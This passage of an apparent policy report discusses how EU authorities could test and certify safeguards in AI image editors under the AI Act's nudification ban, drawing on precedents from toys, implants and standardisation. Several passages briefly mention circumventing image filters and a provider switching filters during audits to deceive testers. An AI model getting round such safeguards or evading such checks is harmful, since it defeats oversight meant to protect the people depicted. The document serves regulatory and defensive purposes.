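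The limit would not excuse individual cases either. The provider would still have to correct reported misuse, and the recitals leave criminal law and victims' remedies under national law in place. A woman whose former partner used a certified editor to undress her in a photograph could still report him to the police, and might have a civil claim against the company. The certificate would not make the picture lawful, though it would be evidence that the company's safeguards met the standard in a test.

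### Germany's dispute over metals in toys

People who agree on how to measure a hazard may still disagree about the limit. In 2009 the EU adopted a directive with new limits for metals in toys. As Courthouse News reports, Germany voted against it because it believed its existing limits for lead, barium, antimony, arsenic and mercury protected children better. Germany then asked the European Commission for permission to keep those limits.

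The EU limits were based on a tolerable daily intake of each metal, which scientists estimated per kilogram of body weight. Legislators allowed toys to contribute 10% of that intake, or 5% for especially toxic metals, because children also take in metals from food and water. Each limit was this share multiplied by the weight of a small child, 7.5 kilograms, and divided by the amount of toy material the child might swallow in a day. The assumed amount was 8 milligrams for material scraped off a toy, 100 for brittle material and 400 for liquid or sticky material.

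The tolerable intake of arsenic was about 1 microgram per kilogram of body weight a day. Five per cent of that for a 7.5-kilogram child is 0.375 micrograms a day. If the child might swallow 8 milligrams of scraped-off paint a day, the limit is about 47 milligrams of arsenic per kilogram of paint. For a liquid toy, of which the child might swallow 400 milligrams, the limit is 0.9 milligrams per kilogram.

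Germany's older limits capped how much of each metal a toy could make available to a child's body in a day, regardless of the material. Comparing them with the EU's limits required converting the units. For arsenic, the old version of the European toy standard had converted the daily amount to 25 milligrams per kilogram, according to the blog post *germany stricter limit on en71 part 3* (2013). By that conversion, Germany's limit was almost twice as strict as the EU's for scraped-off paint but far more lenient for liquids, where the EU allowed 0.9 milligrams per kilogram. Which limit protected children better depended on what the toy was made of and how much of it a child was likely to eat.

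In 2012 the Commission refused to let Germany keep its own limits for arsenic, antimony and mercury, and let it keep those for lead and barium only until July 2013. Germany sued, and the Court of Justice's *Judgment in Case C-360/14 P Germany v Commission* (2015) summarises the outcome. In 2014 the General Court upheld the decision on the first three metals because Germany had not proved that its limits gave better protection. It annulled the decision on lead as contradictory, and did not need to rule on barium because the Commission had already changed the limit. The Court of Justice dismissed Germany's appeal the following year. It confirmed that a member state may judge a health risk differently from EU legislators, even without new scientific evidence, but must show that its own rules protect people better.

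A pass mark for image editors could cause a similar argument. One government might defend a limit per attempt and another a limit per user, and each could point to a product that would fail only under its own rule. The inputs would be less certain than for arsenic, because nobody knows how many prohibited requests a typical service receives, and toxicology can't be used to set a tolerable number of victims. Cutting the share for the most toxic metals from 10% to 5% was a political choice, and so is the choice between 1% and 0.1%. An authority should publish its assumptions and calculation along with the figure, so that critics can challenge a specific step.

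The lead limit shows why that is worthwhile. The 2009 directive allowed 160 milligrams per kilogram in scraped-off material. Germany went to court to keep its old limit, which converted to 90. The EU's current toy regulation allows 23. The limits for arsenic, antimony and mercury in the same material have not changed.

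## Turning the test into a standard with legal effect

If an image editor passes a well-designed test with a failure rate below 1%, an authority may find the result persuasive. But it could also demand a different test or a lower rate, because EU law mentions neither the test nor the 1% threshold. The test and its pass mark gain legal effect only through an instrument that authorities must take into account.

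### Five possible instruments

| Instrument | Who writes it | Time needed | Protection for a provider that passes | How to challenge it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commission guidelines | The Commission | Months | The Commission needs a good reason to depart from them, but courts can ignore them | Indirectly, by contesting a fine |
| Code of practice | Independent experts, with the Commission's support | About seven months for the code on marking AI content | Useful evidence, no presumption of conformity | By not signing, or by contesting a fine |
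| Harmonised standard | European standards bodies, at the Commission's request | Over three years for the first AI Act standard | Presumption of conformity | Formal objection by a member state or Parliament, or a case that reaches the Court of Justice |
| Common specifications | The Commission, with a vote by member states | No example yet under the AI Act | Presumption of conformity | A case before the EU courts, or a member state's request for revision |
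| Amendment of the Act | Parliament and Council, on a Commission proposal | Eight months for the Digital Omnibus, over three years for the original Act | Whatever the amendment grants | A case before the Court of Justice |

Guidelines are the obvious first step, since the Commission has already published a draft on the new bans. Although they are non-binding, they give providers some protection. In a 2005 case about a cartel of district heating pipe makers, the Court of Justice held that the Commission cannot depart from its own guidelines in an individual case without giving reasons compatible with equal treatment. The AI Office is part of the Commission, so a figure in the guidelines would be most useful to the large services that the Office supervises. National authorities have more freedom. The European Union's amending regulation requires member states to take the guidelines into account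 when they apply their rules on penalties, but a national court can still interpret Article 5 differently.

Common specifications are detailed technical rules that the Commission adopts itself when suitable standards are missing. They can include a pass mark, as they do in EU law on diagnostic tests. Under specifications from 2022, the maker of an HIV screening test must try it on at least 400 samples that are positive for HIV-1 and 100 that are positive for HIV-2, and the test must detect them all. If those 500 samples were a random draw, detecting them all would show with 95% confidence that the test misses fewer than about 0.6% of infections. The test must also correctly clear at least 99.5% of uninfected blood donors, in a sample of at least 5,000. A safeguard test likewise needs a limit on misses, a limit on false alarms and a minimum sample for each.

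Article 41 of the AI Act lets the Commission adopt common specifications only after it has asked for a standard and the standards bodies have refused, missed the deadline or delivered an inadequate one. A standard that neglects fundamental rights counts as inadequate.

### From request to presumption

A harmonised standard starts with a formal request from the Commission to the standards bodies, which can decline it. For the AI Act, the Commission sent its request to CEN, the European Committee for Standardisation, and CENELEC, its counterpart for electrical engineering. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, a letter opening an inquiry into the process, dates the request to 22 May 2023, over a year before the Act entered into force. The Commission replaced the request in 2025 to match the final law.

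CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021. National standards bodies such as Germany's DIN send experts, who write the drafts in working groups. The national bodies then comment and vote on the drafts. In its reply to the Ombudsman, the European Commission said that seven of its officials follow JTC 21 as observers. They explain the law to the experts and try to catch problems early, but they don't vote or help with the drafting.

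Once the standards bodies have finished a standard, the European Commission checks whether it accurately reflects the legal provisions, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. For the AI Act, it relies on its own staff, and in February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts as a rehearsal. The Commission can refuse a standard, but says it has no power to interfere with the technical content.

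If the assessment is favourable, the Commission cites the standard in the Official Journal. Companies may follow the standard before then, but only citation creates the presumption of conformity, which an authority can rebut with evidence that a product breaks the law anyway. A company may also ignore the standard and prove compliance another way, which usually costs more.

A member state or the European Parliament can still lodge a formal objection if it thinks a cited standard does not fully meet the requirements. The Commission then decides whether to keep the citation, restrict it or withdraw it. Companies and victims' groups cannot start this procedure, so they would have to persuade a government or Parliament to do it.

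### Three years for one standard

The AI Act standards have gone through these stages slowly. CEN and CENELEC missed their first deadline, in April 2025, and an extended one in August 2025, according to a timeline by the European Parliament's research service.

That October, the two organisations adopted exceptional measures aimed at having the key standards ready by the last quarter of 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). One measure was to ask JTC 21 to form a small group of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. CEN-CENELEC's *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act* reports that the Commission again pressed for the "long-overdue standards" a month later, at JTC 21's meeting in Copenhagen.

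EN 18286, on quality management systems, was the first standard to complete the process. CEN and CENELEC approved it in June 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates its legal effect to 14 October, after the Commission cited it in the Official Journal. That was almost three years and five months after the original request. The other standards were still in development on 21 October, and the quarter that CEN and CENELEC were aiming for is nearly over.

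Legislators postponed the high-risk rules from August 2026 to December 2027 and August 2028, partly because of these delays. The amending regulation also cites the late appointment of national authorities.

A test under Article 5 could not have that kind of grace period, because the ban already applies. If the Commission requested a standard in January 2027 and the work took as long as it did for EN 18286, the standard would be cited in about June 2030. A single test protocol is a narrower task, so it might go faster, but it would require agreement on a politically sensitive failure rate, which EN 18286 did not. As CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) explains, that standard covers how a company organises its work, including governance, documentation and control over an AI system's life cycle. A company could therefore have an exemplary quality system and still offer an image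 editor that carries out one prohibited request in ten.

### Why the presumption does not reach Article 5

Even a finished and cited standard would not create a presumption that a provider's safeguards are adequate under Article 5 of the AI Act. Article 40(1) grants the presumption only for the requirements for high-risk systems in Chapter III, Section 2, and the obligations for general-purpose AI models in Chapter V. Article 5 is in Chapter II. The European Commission's 2025 standardisation request accordingly ties the presumption for high-risk systems to Articles 9 to 15.

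The amending regulation added the new bans but left Article 40(1) unchanged. It did add a passage to Article 40(2), which requires the Commission to request standards that help companies comply with the high-risk rules and other product laws together. Common specifications under Article 41 have the same limits as harmonised standards, so they cannot fill the gap. The Commission also cannot rewrite Article 5 by itself, because Article 5 is not among the provisions it may supplement or amend by delegated act.

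The rules for general-purpose models come closer, because providers of the most capable models have to evaluate them and reduce systemic risks, and a standard for those duties might well include tests of safeguards. But by October 2026 the Commission had not requested one. If it did, the presumption of conformity would cover the model provider's duties under Chapter V, but Article 5 would still apply separately to the finished image editor.

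The gap may exist because most of the original bans, such as the one on social scoring, cover practices that the legislators wanted to stop altogether, and a technical standard has little use for a product that can't be sold. The exemption for adequate safeguards, however, makes a ban depend on how well a product works. This is closer to an ordinary product requirement, but the legislators put it in a chapter that lacks the usual provisions for technical standards.

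Parliament and Council could fix this with a short amendment adding a reference to Article 5(1a) to Articles 40 and 41, so that a standard or a common specification could give a presumption of conformity for preventive safeguards. The presumption should not cover the duty to correct observed or reported misuse, because a test before release can't show that a provider will answer complaints, and a provider that ignores them should not be able to use its certificate as a defence.

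### What a certificate is worth meanwhile

A certificate sold under Article 5 today is only evidence, though it can still be worth buying. An authority will find it harder to prove that safeguards are inadequate if an independent laboratory has found no failures in 299 well-chosen trials, and the result helps the provider satisfy the word "demonstrably" in recital 12. But the authority may still decide that the test was too easy or the limit too high.

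The certificate should therefore state what the laboratory tested, under which protocol and with what result. The statement "Complies with the AI Act" would overstate the result. A general image editor also can't display the CE marking as proof of adequate safeguards, since the AI Act provides for that marking only for high-risk systems.

A test can gain some authority without an amendment. The Commission could ask CEN and CENELEC for an ordinary European standard, which would carry no presumption under Article 5 but would give every laboratory the same protocol. A faster option is a CEN workshop agreement, which interested parties can write in about a year without the full round of national votes. The Commission could then cite the protocol in its guidelines as one acceptable way to show that safeguards work. For systems that the AI Office supervises, this would give providers much of the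 practical security of a presumption, though a court could still disagree.

Enforcement may produce a binding pass mark sooner than any of this. Under the new Article 75b, a company under investigation by the AI Office can offer commitments, and the Office can make them binding and close the case. For instance, the provider of an image editor could promise to keep the editor's failure rate below 1% on a named test and to repeat the test every six months. If the provider broke that promise, the Office could reopen the case and fine the company. The Office must publish its decision, so other companies would learn which commitments it had accepted.

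The drawbacks of such a settlement are that it binds only one company and that the company and officials negotiate it without victims. Later providers would still find the first published figure hard to ignore, so the AI Office should consult outsiders before accepting it.

### The duty to mark AI-generated content

Article 50(2) of the AI Act is the nearest example of the EU having to put vague wording about an AI safeguard into practice. It requires providers to mark AI-generated content in a machine-readable format, using technical solutions that are "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable". The duty has applied since 2 August 2026, and since 2 December to systems already on the market before August.

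Independent experts wrote a code of practice for this duty (Munch, 2026, *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*). They began in November 2025, and the final version appeared on 10 June 2026, less than two months before the duty applied. The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) describes the code as a voluntary set of practical steps.

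In the first draft, from December 2025, the experts turned the adjectives into measures. Providers were to combine several kinds of mark, such as metadata attached to the file and an invisible watermark in the picture, because a screenshot removes the metadata. They were also to offer a free tool for detecting the marks. "Robust" meant that marks were to survive common changes such as cropping and compression, and "reliable" meant that false positives and false negatives were to be kept low.

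The draft did not set a maximum for either kind of error. One company's detector could therefore miss 1% of its marked pictures after compression and another's could miss 20%, and both companies could argue that they had kept errors low. The word "adequate" leaves the same gap in Article 5. The experts had done most of the work by making clear what to measure, but an authority would still have to decide what result is good enough.

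Even a number in the code would have limited legal force. In *European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice on Marking and Labelling AI-Generated* (2026), Jones Day expects the code to become an important reference point for demonstrating compliance. But recital 41 of the amending regulation confirms that such codes give no presumption of conformity. The regulation also removed the Commission's power to approve them by a binding act.

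Under Article 50, the Commission must assess whether following the code of practice is enough to comply with the marking duties. If it finds the code inadequate, it may adopt binding common rules. This gives companies a reason to negotiate seriously, since a weak code might lead to rules they like less. The Act does not provide for a code of practice on Article 5, or for binding rules if a voluntary code fails.

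Companies could still agree on a code. A useful first version would commit them to run the common test and publish their failure and false refusal rates, without yet limiting those rates. The main difficulty is that providers with poor safeguards have the least reason to sign. Meta refused to sign the 2025 code for general-purpose models, and xAI, the maker of Grok, signed only the chapter on safety and security. A code would therefore help show what careful companies can achieve, but it would do little to restrain the others.

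### Who should choose the number

A pass mark for Article 5 would determine how many victims the authorities tolerate. Critics of standardisation object to leaving such decisions to committees with an industry majority. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, counted the members of JTC 21 for a report in early 2025. According to *Big Tech's influence on EU AI standards raises concerns*, an article about its findings, 55% of the 143 members represented companies or consultancies. Only 23 members came from universities and 13 from civil society.

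These counts don't show who won the arguments, and national standards bodies, rather than companies, vote on the final text. But much of the influence over a standard comes from drafting it. A large company can pay an engineer to attend meetings for three years, while a charity for victims of image abuse usually can't.

The standards bodies do involve people from outside industry. The European consumer organisation ANEC contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*, and the European trade union confederation took part in the Copenhagen meeting. The Commission says CEN and CENELEC must report to it every six months on how they have involved small companies and civil society. Companies also know most about how their systems fail, so a committee without them would probably write a worse test.

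In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and meeting minutes, make consultants name their clients, and improve the balance of interests. It based its legal argument on two rulings of the Court of Justice.

The first case, *James Elliott Construction* (2016), concerned a youth centre in Dublin whose floors and ceilings cracked because the crushed rock under it contained pyrite, a mineral that can make the rock swell. The builder sued the supplier after spending about €1.5 million on repairs, and the Irish Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice about a harmonised standard for such rock. The Court ruled that it could interpret the standard because a harmonised standard cited in the Official Journal is part of EU law, even though a private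 body wrote it. It reached this view partly because the Commission initiates, manages and monitors the drafting of such standards.

The Court also held that the presumption attached to the standard did not bind the Irish courts when they decided whether the rock was good enough under the contract of sale. This suggests that a future presumption under Article 5 would mainly protect a provider against the authorities, and would not automatically defeat a civil claim by a woman whose picture the editor had altered.

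*Public.Resource.Org* (2024) concerned public access to harmonised standards. Two nonprofit organisations had asked the Commission for copies of four standards, three of them on toys, and it had refused because the standards bodies hold copyright in the texts and sell them. The Court ruled that there was an overriding public interest in disclosure because people have to be able to see the rules that products must meet. It did not decide whether copyright can protect harmonised standards.

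The Commission told the Ombudsman that it accepts its duty to monitor the process in detail. It also described standardisation as private, market-driven and based on consensus. These positions are compatible enough for a standard on documentation, but much less so for one that sets a pass mark. If JTC 21 settled on 3% and the Commission thought 1% was right, the Commission could refuse to cite the standard and wait for another draft.

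The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration by the Commission, according to its case record (2026). Two days later, the Ombudsman published *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), agreeing with the critics that the process should be more open.

The objection is much stronger against letting a standards body set the limit than against letting it design the test. Toy law already separates the two tasks. Legislators set the limit for arsenic, and a European standard describes how laboratories extract it from a toy and measure it. For image editors, Parliament and Council could set the tolerated failure rate themselves or give that power to the Commission, while engineers work out the sampling, the grading and the rules for test accounts.

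The limit and the test method are not fully separate, because a lenient method can undo a strict limit. EU law caps the tar in a cigarette's smoke at 10 milligrams, and manufacturers measure it with a method from ISO, the international standards organisation. The smoking machine used in the test leaves the ventilation holes in the filter open, whereas a smoker's fingers and lips cover some of them, so people can inhale far more tar than the machine records. A Dutch anti-smoking foundation challenged the method in court. In 2022 the Court of Justice ruled that the ISO method could not be enforced against the general public because the EU had never published it in the Official Journal, although it could bind companies that had access to it.

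An image test could go wrong in the same way if the committee filled the request pool with blunt requests that every filter catches. Victims' groups and independent researchers therefore need a say in the method as well as the limit, and public money for their time.

Openness also has to allow for keeping some test items secret. After *Public.Resource.Org*, anyone could ask to see items included in a harmonised standard, so it would be unwise to put the secret ones there. The standard should be free to read and contain only the public rules and the pass mark, while the laboratories should hold the secret items.

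## Choosing who assesses conformity

Certification requires someone to run the test, grade the pictures and sign the result. Article 5 does not designate anyone to do this, so a certificate is voluntary for now. Its value as evidence depends largely on who issued it.

### Five routes to the market

| Route | Who judges the product | What the assessor sees | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's own declaration | The provider | Anything it chooses to look at | It also chooses the test |
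| Declaration against a standard | The provider, using a published test | The same, plus results that others can compare | It grades its own results |
| Examination by a notified body | An outside body that the provider hires | Documents, data, and a sample or the running system | The assessor depends on its customer |
| Approval by a public authority | An agency | The same, often with raw test data and a factory visit | It is slow and needs scarce public experts |
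| Checks only after release | A market surveillance authority or the AI Office | The product as sold, and internal material on demand | The first victims come before the first check |

A provider that assesses itself can see everything, including the source code, but has the least reason to look for faults. Seck and Maier consider it far from desirable for a provider alone to judge whether a risk is acceptable. Written commitments can have little effect in practice. Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and small apps called Spaces, bans non-consensual sexual imagery, but AI Forensics found that only 3% of the Spaces it audited moderated their own output, according to The Next Web. A formal declaration of conformity carries more legal risk than a platform's own rules, but without a test it doesn't show that the safeguard works.

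Although a standard stops the provider from choosing an easy test, a lenient grader could still bring a failure rate of 1.2% below a 1% limit by calling a few borderline pictures harmless.

Under the AI Act's procedure for high-risk systems, a notified body examines the provider's documentation, quality system, and training and testing data, and it may run its own tests. It can demand access to the trained model only after other checks have proved insufficient. A public agency can go further, as the US FDA does for the riskiest medical devices. The FDA reviews the study data itself, usually inspects the factory, and can keep the product off the market.

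Authorities that check products after release have strong formal powers. The European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* lists access to documentation, data sets and source code, though the Act's specific rights to data sets and source code cover high-risk systems, which most image editors are not. The AI Office has broader power over the providers it supervises. Under the new Article 75a, it can order them to explain their systems and provide access to them, whatever the systems' risk class. It can also inspect the providers' premises and appoint outside auditors.

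Source code is of limited use here because nobody can read a trained model's behaviour from it. But an assessor can use the code to check whether every picture passes through the output filter, while testing from outside can give only partial evidence of this.

### How toys, machines and medical devices choose

A toy maker may declare conformity itself if it has applied harmonised standards that cover every relevant hazard. If a relevant hazard has no standard, or the maker has followed only part of one, a notified body must examine a specimen of the toy. The maker then declares that the toys it produces match the specimen.

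Regulation (EU) 2025/2509, which replaces the current toy directive from August 2030, keeps this choice. It also allows common specifications from the Commission to be used where a standard is missing. A digital product passport, which people can open by scanning a code on the toy, replaces the separate declaration and makes customs checks easier. As the Council of the EU explains in the recitals, cybersecurity law similarly requires outside assessment of internet-connected toys that talk or film, unless the maker has applied the relevant standards, common specifications or a sufficiently strict certification scheme.

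The 2023 machinery regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, sorts products by danger. Makers of most machines can assess their own products. Makers of certain dangerous machines, such as many circular saws and hand-fed metal presses, can do so only if standards or common specifications cover all the relevant requirements. Six categories always need assessment by an outside body, including vehicle lifts, cartridge-operated nail guns and safety components that use machine learning and change their own behaviour. The previous directive was less strict about these six, since it let makers of every listed machine avoid outside examination by following a standard.

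Medical device law uses four risk classes. Makers of class I devices, such as ordinary wheelchairs, usually assess themselves. From class IIa upwards, a notified body must approve the maker's quality system. It also reads the technical files for a sample of class IIa and IIb devices and for all class III devices, which include heart valves and breast implants.

The toy rules require outside examination mainly when no trusted standard exists, while the other two sectors give more weight to how badly a product could hurt someone. An image editor that accepts photographs of real people would need outside examination on either ground, since no standard for its safeguards exists and the harm can be severe. Outside examination can fail, however, as it did in one of the EU's worst product scandals.

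### The PIP breast implants

The French breast implant maker Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) hired TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company, as its notified body. TÜV approved PIP's quality system and examined the design file, which specified an approved medical silicone. But PIP filled most of its implants with a cheaper silicone meant for industrial use.

TÜV visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced its visits in advance. PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, later told French police that his staff hid the evidence before the auditors came. The auditors checked the procedures and papers that PIP showed them, but they did not test implants or go through the company's purchase records.

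In March 2010, after surgeons reported an unusual number of ruptures, French inspectors found the unapproved silicone. By then, an estimated 300,000 to 400,000 women worldwide had received PIP implants. A British expert group concluded in 2012 that these implants were two to six times as likely to rupture as other brands, though it found no evidence of a long-term threat to health. In 2013, a French court sentenced Mas to four years in prison for fraud.

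The FDA had inspected the same factory in 2000, when PIP wanted to sell saline implants in the United States. The agency's warning letter listed 11 departures from good manufacturing practice. This suggests that an inspector who did not depend on PIP for fees was more willing to find fault, though the inspection concerned a different product and so does not prove that a public agency would have caught the silicone fraud.

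### The Schmitt ruling

Elisabeth Schmitt received PIP implants in Germany in 2008 and had them removed after the discovery. PIP was insolvent, so she sued TÜV for €40,000. She argued that if TÜV had checked delivery notes and invoices, it would have seen that PIP was not using an approved silicone. Germany's Federal Court of Justice asked the EU's highest court what the medical device directive required of a notified body.

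The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-219/15* (2017) held that a notified body had no general duty to carry out unannounced inspections, examine devices or read the manufacturer's business records. But if it had evidence that a device might not comply, it had to take all the steps necessary to meet its obligations. The Court added that notified bodies are there to protect patients, but left the conditions under which patients can claim damages from them to national law.

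A duty that arises only once there is evidence works poorly when a company hides it. But the Court was interpreting the directive as it stood, which did not require unannounced visits.

National courts reached different results. National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies* reports that a court in Toulon found TÜV liable in 2013, even though PIP had systematically deceived it, while German courts had rejected such claims. An appeal court overturned the Toulon judgment in 2015, but France's highest civil court revived the case, and in 2021 the Paris Court of Appeal found TÜV negligent. In Germany, Schmitt lost in 2017 because nobody had shown that TÜV had reason to suspect PIP. In 2020, the same court accepted in another PIP case that notified bodies can in principle be liable to patients.

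An assessor of image editors would face similar uncertainty. Any scheme should therefore specify when a laboratory is liable to the people in the pictures, and require it to carry insurance.

### Unannounced audits and checks on materials

The European Commission had already responded to the scandal in 2013 by recommending that notified bodies visit manufacturers unannounced at least once every three years, with at least two auditors, and test recently produced devices. After the Schmitt ruling, Informa Pharma Intelligence's *EU Court Ruling Throws Confusion On Need For Notified Body Unannounced Inspections* reported uncertainty about whether such audits were still needed. The Medical Device Regulation, adopted two months later, made them compulsory.

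Notified bodies must now audit manufacturers at least once a year and make an unannounced visit at least once every five years. They must keep the plan for these visits secret from the manufacturer. During each visit they test a sample of the devices, and they may take samples from the market. For class III devices, they must check, where appropriate, that the quantities of material a company bought or made match the quantities in its finished products. In PIP's case, this check would have revealed that the company was buying too little medical silicone for the number of implants it sold.

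The EU also tightened the vetting of notified bodies, with experts from other countries taking part. As a result, too few bodies qualified in time to reassess every device under the new rules, and in 2023 the EU postponed the deadlines for many older devices to 2027 or 2028. A compulsory scheme for image editors could face the same shortage if legislators created the duty before the laboratories existed.

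### Testing the version the public uses

The provider of a hosted image editor can mislead testers more easily than PIP, whose employees had to move barrels of silicone before an audit. The provider can switch to a stricter filter in seconds and switch back once the testers have gone. It may have a financial motive too, because the computing power that filters use costs money.

Unannounced tests through ordinary accounts are the main defence, but an assessor can also do the equivalent of the check on materials by comparing the number of pictures the service delivered with the number its output filter examined. If the service in the running example delivers 10 million pictures in a day and the filter's records show only 8 million checks, one picture in five reached a user unfiltered. A dishonest provider could falsify both records, but it would find it harder to falsify the bills from an outside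 company that supplies the filter or the computers.

The PIP case is also a reason not to accept a quality-system certificate, such as one under EN 18286, as proof of adequate safeguards. TÜV approved a quality system whose documents appeared to be in order, while the factory made a product that didn't match them.

### Which providers could declare for themselves

Regulators could follow the machinery law and list the services that always need an outside assessor. The list should include services that edit uploaded photographs of people, services that post their results in public, and services intended for consensual intimate images. The last kind may have few users, but its safeguards depend on the consent check, and an error in that check produces the material the law forbids.

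Providers of generators that work only from text could declare conformity themselves once a common test exists. They should have to publish their failure and false refusal rates and keep the graded outputs securely, so that an authority could have them graded again.

Many small apps send their users' requests to a larger company's model. If that company's service has a certificate and the app has not changed the service's filters, the app's provider could rely on the certificate and run a short test to confirm that the filters still work. An app whose connection to the model bypasses the filters would need a full test.

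Few providers can lawfully run a full test of safeguards against child sexual abuse material. Assessing these safeguards will therefore usually require an authorised body or proxy tests, even where providers could otherwise assess their own generators.

These categories would only be recommendations at first. The AI Office could give them some force when it settles an investigation, by accepting a provider's commitments only if they name an independent laboratory.

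### Who has the skill to test

Notified bodies know how to run repeatable tests and keep records that stand up in court. The European Union's amending regulation lists codes for the kinds of AI a notified body is competent to assess, including AIH 0301 for generative AI. A body with that code would be a natural candidate to assess safeguards, but the code covers assessments of high-risk systems and so gives the body no official role under Article 5. The body may also understand software documentation without ever having tried to get past an image filter.

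Public institutes such as the UK AI Security Institute have more of that experience, but it would be awkward for an institute that advises developers on their safeguards to then fail those safeguards. Such institutes would be more useful writing the secret test items, training the laboratories and checking their work.

Private certification can start fastest. Britain's Age Check Certification Scheme, a private company with national accreditation, already tests whether online age checks work. The Australian government hired it to run a large trial of age-check products in 2025. A similar scheme for image safeguards could begin without new legislation, at least for pictures of adults who have consented. National accreditation bodies could assess its laboratories under ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing laboratories.

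Security companies have found many of the known weaknesses in image generators, but some also sell protection against them. A company that sells a filter should not be able to certify a service that uses it, or fail a service that uses a competitor's filter.

### Payment and independence

A large provider can afford the basic labour. Grading 1,049 trials at one minute per picture takes about 17 hours, and 29 human testers working for an hour each add 29 hours. Writing the requests, recruiting donors and testing several languages would cost more. Public funds could help small providers with these costs, but taxpayers have little reason to pay them for a company worth billions.

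Making the provider pay for the assessment is reasonable, but letting it choose the assessor is riskier. In 2013, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan reported on an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. These auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. Those auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the limit, and the factories then polluted less.

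The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show which mattered most. All of these changes would be possible for image editors. The amending regulation already adopts part of this approach for high-risk systems that the AI Office supervises and that need outside assessment. The provider applies to the Commission, which assigns the assessment to a notified body, and the provider pays that body directly. If the body does the work badly, the Commission can withdraw the task immediately.

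A scheme for Article 5 could assign laboratories in the same way and have a second laboratory repeat a random sample of tests. Medical device law adds another sensible precaution, that the same lead auditor should generally not audit one manufacturer for more than three consecutive years. The scheme should also publish each laboratory's pass rate. A high rate may just mean that the laboratory tested good safeguards, but random assignment would make that less likely.

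### Which authorities can act now

Member states had until 2 August 2025 to designate their AI Act authorities, and most missed the deadline. In March 2026 the European Commission's list of national contact points covered eight of the 27 member states, according to the European Parliament's Members' Research Service (2026). The Commission's page lists Cyprus, Ireland, Italy, Latvia, Lithuania, Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain, but marks the last three as awaiting a final national decision.

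The list does not reliably show who can issue a fine. Denmark is missing from it, although its AI law has been in force since August 2025. Luxembourg is on it, but an official at its data protection authority said in June that the authority could not enforce the AI Act until the national law passed (Soares, 2026, *EU Lawmakers Move to Ban AI Nudifiers, but Enforcement Remains Unclear*). The same official said Italy and Denmark were among the few countries that could already enforce the ban on AI nudifiers.

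A fuller count from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, gives the position on 17 June 2026:

| Status | Member states |
|---|---|
| Both a market surveillance and a notifying authority designated | Cyprus, Denmark, Finland, Hungary, Ireland, Italy, Lithuania, Malta, Slovenia |
| Draft law, announcement or only one authority | Czech Republic, France, Germany, Latvia, Luxembourg, Netherlands, Poland, Portugal, Romania, Slovakia, Spain, Sweden |
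| No authority designated | Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia, Greece |

The situation has improved since then. Köver reports that Germany's Federal Network Agency has been responsible since the summer and has received more than 40 new posts for the work. Ireland set up its AI Office, which coordinates 15 existing authorities, about five months before the ban took effect. Other states may also have caught up, but no complete count from after June is available.

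The gaps matter less for the best-known chatbots, because the AI Office alone supervises most of them. If a national authority suspects the provider of one of these chatbots of breaking the Act, it can ask the Office to step in, and the Office must say within four months whether it will. But the Office has limited capacity. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put its model evaluation unit at 36 people in July, who also have to deal with risks such as cyberattacks. The amending regulation provides for adequate resources for the Office but gives no figure.

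National authorities are responsible for most independent undressing sites. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) describes research for Green members of the European Parliament, which found that nine of the ten leading sites were still online in the EU on the afternoon of 2 December. The ten sites had drawn more than six million visits from the EU in October. It was too soon to judge enforcement a few hours into the ban, though these are easy cases that don't require laboratory testing.

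The Commission first acted against the distribution of nudification apps. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission sent information requests to Google Play, Google Search, Apple's App Store and Meta on the day the ban began. It used the Digital Services Act, which lets it ask how the apps reach users without first deciding whether any particular safeguard is adequate.

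## Keeping a certified safeguard effective after release

A laboratory can test only the current version of an image editor against known methods of misuse. Over the following year, the provider may replace the model several times, and people will find new ways to misuse it, as White Circle's program did with DALL·E 3 after older attacks had stopped working. Competitors may also improve, so a failure rate of 1% could match the state of the art in January and be well behind it by December, even if the product hasn't changed.

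A certificate needs an expiry date. Notified bodies may certify a medical device for up to five years, which would be far too long for an image editor. One year seems reasonable, because the list of AI tools that testers may use needs updating at least that often. Between tests, the provider has to monitor for misuse, which the AI Act already requires in part.

### The duty to correct misuse

Under Article 5, a provider needs safeguards "to correct observed or reported misuse" as well as to prevent it. The law does not define "correct". Suppose a woman reports that someone used the service in the running example to undress her in a photograph. The provider could help her by deleting its copies of the picture and suspending the user, though it can't retrieve a picture the user has already saved. Or it could protect other people by finding out why the filter missed the request and repairing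 the filter. Recital 12 of the European Union's amending regulation supports requiring both, because it separately mentions correcting the prohibited outcome and correcting misuse, including circumvention of the safeguards.

The recital adds that when providers keep effective control of a system, for instance by running it on their own website, their safeguards "could include following and reporting methods for misuse cases". This presumably means keeping track of cases and giving people a way to report them. These safeguards must comply with EU privacy law, so a provider can't simply keep every uploaded photograph in case it later needs one as evidence.

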